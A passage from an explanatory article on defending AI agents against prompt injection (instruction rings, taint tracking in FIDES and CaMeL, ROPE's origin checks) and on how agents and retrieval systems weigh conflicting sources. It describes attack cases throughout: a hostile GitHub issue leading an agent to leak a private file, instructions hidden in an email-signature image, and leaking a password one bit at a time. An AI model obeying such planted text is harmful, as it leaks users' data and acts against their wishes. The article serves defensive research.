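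A judge compared the models' answers to 805 general requests with those of the original models. After a correction for length, it preferred the new LLaMA model's answers 48.8% of the time (50% would mean equal quality). Without the first training stage, the figure fell to 28.7%. But these requests don't involve untrusted documents, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that has to read web pages.

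The larger difficulty is deciding what to put in Ring 3. The second training stage puts only the planted instruction in Ring 3 and the surrounding document in Ring 2. A real agent program can't identify which sentence in a bug report is the attack. If it puts the whole report in Ring 3, the model can hardly use any of it, as Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge. If it puts the report in Ring 2, the attack goes into Ring 2 as well. The method is therefore closest to masking, and suits text that the agent can do without. An attacker can't change the ring, but can still exploit any outside text that the program has to let the model read.

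### Letting an action inherit distrust

Taint tracking puts the restriction outside the model. Every piece of data has a label, and an action inherits the lowest trust of the data that shaped it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to an agent called FIDES. They track who may read the data as well as how far to trust it. For data a and b, the rules are

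trust(result) = lower of trust(a) and trust(b)

readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Nobody can tell exactly which words in the context influenced a model's output, so FIDES assumes that all of them did, as in the looser of Biba's two policies. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Ordinary code then applies two rules before a tool call, so persuasive wording can't change the result. A consequential action, such as sending a message, must come only from trusted data, and everyone who will see the data an action sends must have permission to read it.

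Applied simply, these rules block a lot of useful work. Suppose the user asks the model to send the top three emails to a colleague in a message. Once the model has read the emails, its context is untrusted and it can't send anything. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a variable, a named container whose contents stay out of the model's context. The model can then issue the command to send the variable's contents while its context is still trusted. If the task requires information from the contents, the model can query a quarantined model for a restricted answer, and the label records how much information that type of answer can hold.

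With both rules enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent under the same rules with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

According to *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL, also from 2025, turns the user's request into a program and records the source of each value the program handles. Its strict mode also tracks implicit flows, where untrusted data decides what happens without supplying any of the values. For example, an issue might determine whether the agent applies the label "urgent", even though the word came from the user. In tests by Choi and colleagues, strict CaMeL was the only defence that stopped every forged-data attack, but the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

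The attacker's remaining options depend on which values the rules cover. *SPA* (2026) points out that a plan can follow the user's wishes exactly while an attacker supplies the bank account number. FIDES can therefore require a trusted recipient even when it allows an untrusted message. An attacker who can't steer the agent may still be able to stop it, because adding any untrusted text to its context can block its next action. These systems also assume that the agent's tool descriptions are trustworthy, but *SPA* notes that a malicious description can mislead the agent before it reads any outside text.

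### ROPE's three accepted origins

ROPE, published in August 2026, tries to block fewer legitimate actions by checking individual values instead of the whole context. It accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, from three origins:

- the user's request, or the user's own identity on the platform
- an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from Lily's verified address
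- protected fields in the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past orders

Which of these counts for a particular value depends on the task. ROPE works in four steps:

1. Developers list every tool that can change something, mark its sensitive values and give each a default rule.
2. A separate model, the router, reads the user's request and trusted facts about the account. It identifies the sources the user named and adjusts the rules for this task. It never sees outside text.
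3. As the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of each tool result from the platform's metadata.
4. Before a tool changes anything, the code checks that each value with an origin rule appears, complete, in text from an accepted origin. An email that mentions notevil.com doesn't make evil.com acceptable.

In one task, the user asks the agent to download and summarise a document that Lily linked to in an email, then send her the summary. A competing defence made its plan before the agent had seen Lily's email, so it guessed her address and sent the summary to the wrong one. ROPE accepted the address from her authenticated email.

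Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark with tasks in GitHub, shopping and daily life. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | No tasks completed |

Across four models, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and attacks that adapted to ROPE did hardly any better. These agent models are old, and a newer one would probably complete more tasks. The router was a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper routers loosened more rules and let 1.6% to 5.8% of attacks through. Those attacks failed when the router was forbidden to loosen any default, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

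On the two benchmarks in the study, 51 fixed attacks succeeded. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user (such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel), which ROPE doesn't check. In another 21, the agent sent hostile content to a recipient the user had chosen, such as a phishing link to a colleague. In the last 7, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by text that an attacker could write. An attacker may also persuade the agent to choose the wrong value from an accepted origin, because ROPE checks where a value appears, not why the agent chose it.

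ROPE also blocks some legitimate requests. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, an unauthenticated document, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would have blocked a payment to an attacker's account number for the same reason. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something, 83 had this problem.

### An issue, a private file and a comment

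Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to answer issue 123 in a public repository. A stranger wrote the issue, which claims that a setting is wrong and asks for the contents of a private configuration file. The agent reads the issue, opens the file and tries to post the contents as a public comment.

The context starts out trusted and readable by anyone. It becomes untrusted when the agent reads the issue, and once the agent then reads the file, only the maintainer's team may read the context. The table shows what each rule does, assuming that reading is harmless in itself.

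| Rule | Read the issue | Read the private file | Post the comment | Honest work it also blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source named in the prompt | Allowed | Allowed, unless the model refuses | Allowed, unless the model refuses | None directly |
| GitHub's filter, minimum "approved" | Blocked | Not reached through this issue | Not reached through this issue | Answering a stranger's report |
| Consequential actions need trusted data | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Any comment after reading the issue |
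| Readers must have permission | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | A comment that uses a harmless fact from the file |
| ROPE, with the comment's wording left free | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | None in this case |

ROPE lets this leak through because the maintainer named the issue, so the destination is legitimate. The agent normally composes the wording of a reply itself, so that wording won't appear in any accepted source. A developer could restrict the wording too, but then the agent couldn't write an answer. To keep private data out of public comments, ROPE needs a separate rule about who may read the data.

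Now suppose the stranger is honest and only wants to know whether the program works on Windows 11. The answer is in the team's private test log. Because the agent has read the issue, the rule on consequential actions blocks it from answering, or even from asking "Which version are you using?" The rule on readers allows that question until the agent opens the log, and then blocks the harmless answer "yes".

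A compromise is to block a comment only when the context is untrusted and contains data the public may not read. This applies Willison's lethal trifecta as a rule. The agent can now ask which version the stranger uses, and the configuration file stays private. But it still can't say "yes" after opening the log, and a hostile issue could still get it to post a phishing link in the maintainer's name.

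A system like FIDES could instead have a quarantined model read the issue and the log, and let only a yes or no reach the public comment. This would answer the honest question while revealing one bit. But an attacker could use the same permission to ask about a password. A password of eight random digits and upper- and lower-case letters holds about 48 bits, so 48 well-chosen issues could reveal it if nobody noticed. For a public project, it may be simpler to have the maintainer approve any comment the agent writes after opening private files.

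### How labels get lost

The rules in that example work only if the labels are still attached when the agent acts. A summary of twenty issues should have the trust level of the least trusted issue, but many programs treat a summary as the model's own writing. The four rings have this weakness because they put everything the model has written in Ring 1. If the model summarises a stranger's text and later reads the summary, the stranger's claims move from Ring 3 to Ring 1.

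Choi and colleagues found a label loss of this kind in CaMeL's normal mode. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the program failed to copy the "untrusted" label to the new value. Forged-data attacks then worked 23.1% of the time, barely less than the 25.0% without tracking. The researchers reported the label loss to CaMeL's developers as a bug.

The problem lasts longer when an agent stores a fake bank's phone number in memory without the site it came from. To prevent this, the program would have to save the label with the number and restore it whenever the number is read. But a memory file that combines many sources will eventually become untrusted as a whole unless the program labels each entry separately.

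Each snippet in a search result also needs its own label. The search engine may be trusted, but the snippets quote pages that anyone may have written. If the program labels the whole result by the tool that returned it, an attacker's sentence gets the search engine's trust rating.

Messages between agents can lose their labels by accident or because an attacker has taken over an agent. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. One agent decoded the image and passed the text to others, which treated it as ordinary output from another agent. With no defence, all the attacks in the test leaked data, and 62.5% got past a scanner for suspicious words. Ordinary taint tracking stopped the attacks within a single program but failed when the label had to pass through a compromised agent.

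*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. It lists tracking the history of memories and of messages between agents among the open problems, and finds that few systems report any protection against tampering with the records.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature can protect a label or a text in transit. The sender computes it from the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text was signed with that private key and hasn't changed since. In email, this lets a program distinguish a message sent from Alice's verified address from a stranger's message that only displays her name.

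Yocam and colleagues use a related method, a keyed code that only holders of a secret key can create or check. The software that runs the tools keeps the key and computes a code from the text, its trust label and its history. An agent that changes "untrusted" to "trusted" can't produce a matching code, but it could present a genuine label that belongs to another, trusted text. The software therefore keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context and checks that record before a sensitive action. These checks stopped all the attacks in the test. They also blocked a third of the legitimate tasks until the researchers added an audited way to mark checked content as trusted.

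A signature doesn't give the signer any authority over the agent. In Ma and colleagues' example, a signed advertisement is authentic, but the user never asked the agent to act on it. ROPE accepts a signed source only if the user named it.

Like GitHub's author association, a signature doesn't show who first wrote the words. If Alice forwards a stranger's bug report, her signature covers the stranger's text too. A thief who has her key can also sign as her. Even when Alice wrote the message herself, she may have recommended the wrong fix.

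## What provenance says about whether a text is true

Suppose Alice signs a message that recommends the wrong fix, believing it will work. The message does harm because the agent believes it. It contains no planted instruction, so defences against injection let it through. They do little better against fake reviews and outdated forum answers, which do harm in the same way.

When sources disagree, an agent needs some way to weigh them, and where each text came from is part of the evidence. Reading only one source wouldn't avoid this, because the agent would still have to choose which one.

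### Weighing sources that disagree

Suppose four sources answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program works on Windows 11. One source, which is right 90% of the time on questions like this, answers yes. The other three, each right 60% of the time, answer no. A simple vote would go to "no", three to one.

The standard method gives each source a weight equal to the log-odds of its reliability, where *p* is the chance that the source is right:

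weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The agent adds up the weights on each side. It also adds the log of the prior odds, which is zero if both answers seemed equally likely before it read anything. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero because it is no better than a coin toss. A source that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

In this case, the single source has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20. The other three each have a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for a total of 1.22. The difference is 0.98, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "yes", a probability of 73%. It would take six of the weaker sources to outweigh the stronger one.

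Adding the weights is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. If the three weaker sources are copies of one text, they should count as one source.

| The three weaker sources | Odds in favour of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Two copies of one text, and one independent | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three copies of one text | 6 to 1 | 86% |

Learning that the three sources are copies strengthens the case for the single source as much as raising its reliability from 90% to about 95% would. An agent that scores reputation carefully but ignores copying can therefore badly misjudge how much evidence it has.

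A record of where a text came from can reveal copying, for instance when three sites quote the same release notes. Without one, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts, since independent sources that are right will also agree. Sources can also rely on the same material without copying its wording. For example, three forum users may give the same wrong answer in their own words because they all read the same outdated manual.

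### What makes a text convincing to a model

Most agents don't calculate any of this. They put the conflicting pages into the model's context, and the model produces an answer.

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one paragraph from each side and recorded which answer the model gave. How closely a paragraph matched the question mattered most. Models gave a paragraph's answer noticeably more often when a line was added at the top stating that the text was about that question. Adding scientific references had little effect or made models give that answer less often.

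The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. Wan and colleagues also didn't show them the web address or date, so the study tests the effect of the wording, not of a site's reputation.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how a source attribution alone affects which fact a model reports. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, place or product. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and asked the models for the fact. Since the models couldn't know the answer and both values were plausible, any consistent shift in their answers had to come from the attribution.

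The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The social media usernames followed the pattern Reddit suggests to new users, so the test is fairly close to one using anonymous forum posts, though these posts contained tables instead of ordinary prose. All the models favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

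A ranking like this may be a sensible default. But the same experiment shows that the models handle copying badly. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against social media tables in three ways:

| What the model saw against the government table | Average shift towards the social media answer |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users' identical tables, printed separately | 34 points |
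| One table attributed to both users | 6 points |

Printing one user's table twice made every model favour the social media answer, even though the repetition adds no evidence. A second user, if independent, does add some evidence, but naming one had little effect when the table appeared only once. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text. An attacker could exploit this by posting the same false claim on several pages, and an honest error copied by many sites could mislead the models in the same way.

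Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. In a real system, a program could remove exact duplicates before the model reads anything, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The tests also required an immediate answer, and a model that reasons step by step first might do better.

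A model's answers about which sources it finds credible do not reliably predict its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models significantly favoured one kind of source when asked directly and the other kind when they had to resolve a conflict.

### Familiar names in news, research and shopping

Real publishers have reputations that models could have learned in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of items with the same content but different source names. Some of the models' preferences depended sensibly on the subject. They chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision.

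With real news, the outlet's name could affect a model's choice more than the article's content. For each of 3,855 events, the researchers asked the models to choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar lean in the news outlets that ChatGPT and Claude cited, but less evidence of it in Gemini.

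These studies measure which sources models choose, not whether the choices are correct. A preference for one newspaper could make an agent more accurate if that newspaper makes fewer mistakes. To show that a preference does harm, a study needs an independent measure of quality.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers, and let them search the live web. A separate model, which didn't see the site's name, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers showed each list of results in every rotation so that position couldn't explain the outcome, then compared results from different domains that met the same requirements.

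Each of the 12 models favoured some domains and avoided others, and these were mostly the same across models. All of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. In effect, these models already rate sources by domain name, even when the agent's developer hasn't asked for it.

The next test paired results where one met one fewer requirement than the other. In cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects) when that result came from a favoured domain and the better one came from an avoided domain. It picked the worse result 2% of the time when the domains were reversed, and 19% of the time when neither domain was favoured or avoided.

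This could partly reflect real differences that the listed requirements missed, such as a shop's returns policy. But the name itself also has an effect. When Song and colleagues switched the names on pairs of results and left the text unchanged, results did better under the favoured name in every model and subject, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points.

Some of that effect may be reasonable guesswork. If a listing doesn't state the price, a shop's reputation for low prices is useful information. Once both listings state the same price, that reputation should stop mattering. In a test of five models, adding an identical price weakened the preference, but by only 3 to 7 points in three of them. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time.

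The researchers also showed how training can create such a habit. They invented pairs of shops and trained small models to choose the better of two products. In 80% of the training examples, the better product carried the name of the same shop in the pair. When the trained models had to choose between equally good products, they picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. They had learned a fact about the training examples and applied it to choices where it didn't help. Models trained with that shop's name on the better product in half of the examples picked the shop about half the time.

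### Retrieval that takes reliability into account

A developer can also put source weights in ordinary code, where they are at least visible. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents that resemble the question and adds them to the model's prompt. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's similarity score by a fixed weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user-generated content.

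When this was tested on 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But "relevant" here means on the right topic, which shouldn't depend on who published the document, so the gain may reflect the makeup of this small collection more than the reliability of the sources.

The result for false content is weaker. The collection included ten misleading documents, all labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. They took up 16 of the 50 places in the results without the weights and 14 with them. For two of the questions, the weighted system returned more of them. Misleading documents with false source labels were even harder to suppress.

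The weights also heavily penalize good forum answers. A user-generated document with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36. A peer-reviewed article with a similarity of only 0.38 scores higher, even if it barely touches on the question.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights instead of setting them by hand:

1. The program asks a set of factual questions and has a model answer each one separately from each source's documents.
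2. It takes a vote on each question, at first giving every source the same weight.
3. It rates each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, leaving out questions the source doesn't cover.
4. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

When a user later asks a question, the program consults the most reliable sources that have something relevant, usually four. With 1,000 simulated sources, this gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for consulting all 1,000, and used less than 1% as much text.

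In another simulation, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple majority voting became much less accurate once more than four were of the bad kind, while the weighted method held up well. The researchers also tried the method on three real sources, using news search results to check their claims:

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Share according to fact-checks |
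|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| A news account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These estimates are fairly close, but they describe particular samples of claims. Fact-checkers tend to examine doubtful statements, so Politician A is probably right more often than 16.5% of the time overall. Hwang and colleagues also note that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. For example, a vote among sources is of little use if only one person has written about the bug.

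Their formula gives a source with reliability *w* a weight of *Nw* − 1 instead of its log-odds, where *N* is normally the number of sources. In the earlier example with four sources, the strong one gets 2.6 and the three weak ones get a combined 4.2, so the less likely answer wins. The researchers allow a smaller *N*. Setting it to 2, the number of possible answers, gives 0.8 against 0.6, and the strong source wins again.

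Changing the formula wouldn't help with copying, because the method treats agreement as a sign of truth. Suppose the three weak sources are copies of each other and all four sources answer every question. The copies win every vote, so the program rates them 100% reliable. The strong source agrees with them only 58% of the time (when both are right or both are wrong), so the program rates it 58% reliable, and repeating the steps doesn't change these ratings.

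### What votes and dates say about an answer

Sites like Stack Overflow show votes, accepted answers, edit histories and dates, which give an agent more detail than a domain rating does. These signals can mislead an agent even when everyone is honest, and people can also manipulate them.

An agent that treats votes on an answer as independent sources will be far too confident. If 20 upvotes came from people who judged independently and each had a 60% chance of being right, the odds in the answer's favour would be over 3,000 to 1. But voters can see the existing score, and many vote because an answer looks right or because others have recommended it. If the 20 votes contain only as much information as two independent judgements, the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%.

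As with hostile answers, people may vote for an insecure answer because it solved their problem. Suppose a program refuses to connect to a server because of a certificate error, and an answer recommends turning off certificate checks. The error disappears, but the program will now also connect to an impostor's server, and the voters would see no sign of this. More votes wouldn't help, because each voter tested only whether the error went away, and that test can't detect the flaw.

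An asker's acceptance of an answer is more informative than a casual vote because the asker had the problem and may well have tried the fix. But it reflects one person's experience on one machine, and someone who needed to ask may not be able to judge the fix's side effects.

Dates matter because software changes. An answer from 2016 may be right for version 2 of a library and wrong for version 5, and it has had more time to collect votes than a newer answer. An agent can often tell whether the answer applies by checking which version the user has. Wan and colleagues found similar cases across the web, where sources appeared to conflict only because they were written at different times or were about different things. One page said that coral snakes live in Africa and another placed them in the south-eastern United States, but the pages were describing different groups of snakes.

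Edits can bring an old answer up to date, so a recent edit is a good sign if it fixes a reported failure, but it is weak evidence if it only corrects spelling. Comments may be more useful than the score, because a comment such as "this fails on version 5" gives the agent a specific claim to check.

It is risky to rely on a model to weigh all these signals properly. Khan and colleagues found that models use credentials inconsistently. For example, a model could treat a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding date. A developer who wants votes to have a specific effect should calculate it with ordinary code.

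### Rating the site or the claim

A site rating is useful mainly because it takes little work to use and is available before the agent reads anything. An agent with 50 search results and time to open five has to choose somehow, and a site's record is better than nothing. The agent also has no practical way to check some claims itself. It can't measure the side effects of a drug, for example, so it has to rely on institutions that have.

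But a site can be reliable about one thing and unreliable about another. A kettle manufacturer's website is probably right about the kettle's voltage but a poor guide to whether it leaks after a year. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), a study of AI search engines and political questions, favours citing primary sources but notes that they may present only their good side. It recommends including outside sources, such as other people's reviews, when there are doubts about a primary source.

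Site ratings can also hide the best answer. The maintainer who explained a rare bug in a GitHub issue may be the only person who understands it, but a low weight for user-generated content would rank that explanation below a general article from a well-known publisher. A new specialist site can also be ranked too low, because it has no record and can't build one if agents never choose it. Song and colleagues warn that the effect could grow if agents' choices become training data for later models.

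Rating individual claims avoids some of this, but requires a different kind of record. Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that influenced an agent's conclusion and evidence that supports it. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Taint tracking records possible influence, which is what matters for security. Judging whether a conclusion is true requires knowing which passage supports each claim and whether anything contradicts that claim.

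Coding agents have an unusual advantage because they can test many claims. Suppose official documentation that is right 90% of the time says a setting has no effect on a bug. A forum answer that is right 60% of the time says changing the setting fixes it. With even prior odds, the forum answer has about a 14% chance of being right. The agent then changes the setting in a sandbox, and the bug disappears. If a real fix would pass this test 95% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, the chance that the forum answer is right rises to 76%.

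A single test has outweighed the difference in reputation, but it has shown only that the change works. The agent should still check what else the change does before using it outside the sandbox. It can't run such a test for someone who wants to know which hotel is quiet at night, so it has to go back to considering who wrote the reviews and whether they wrote them independently.
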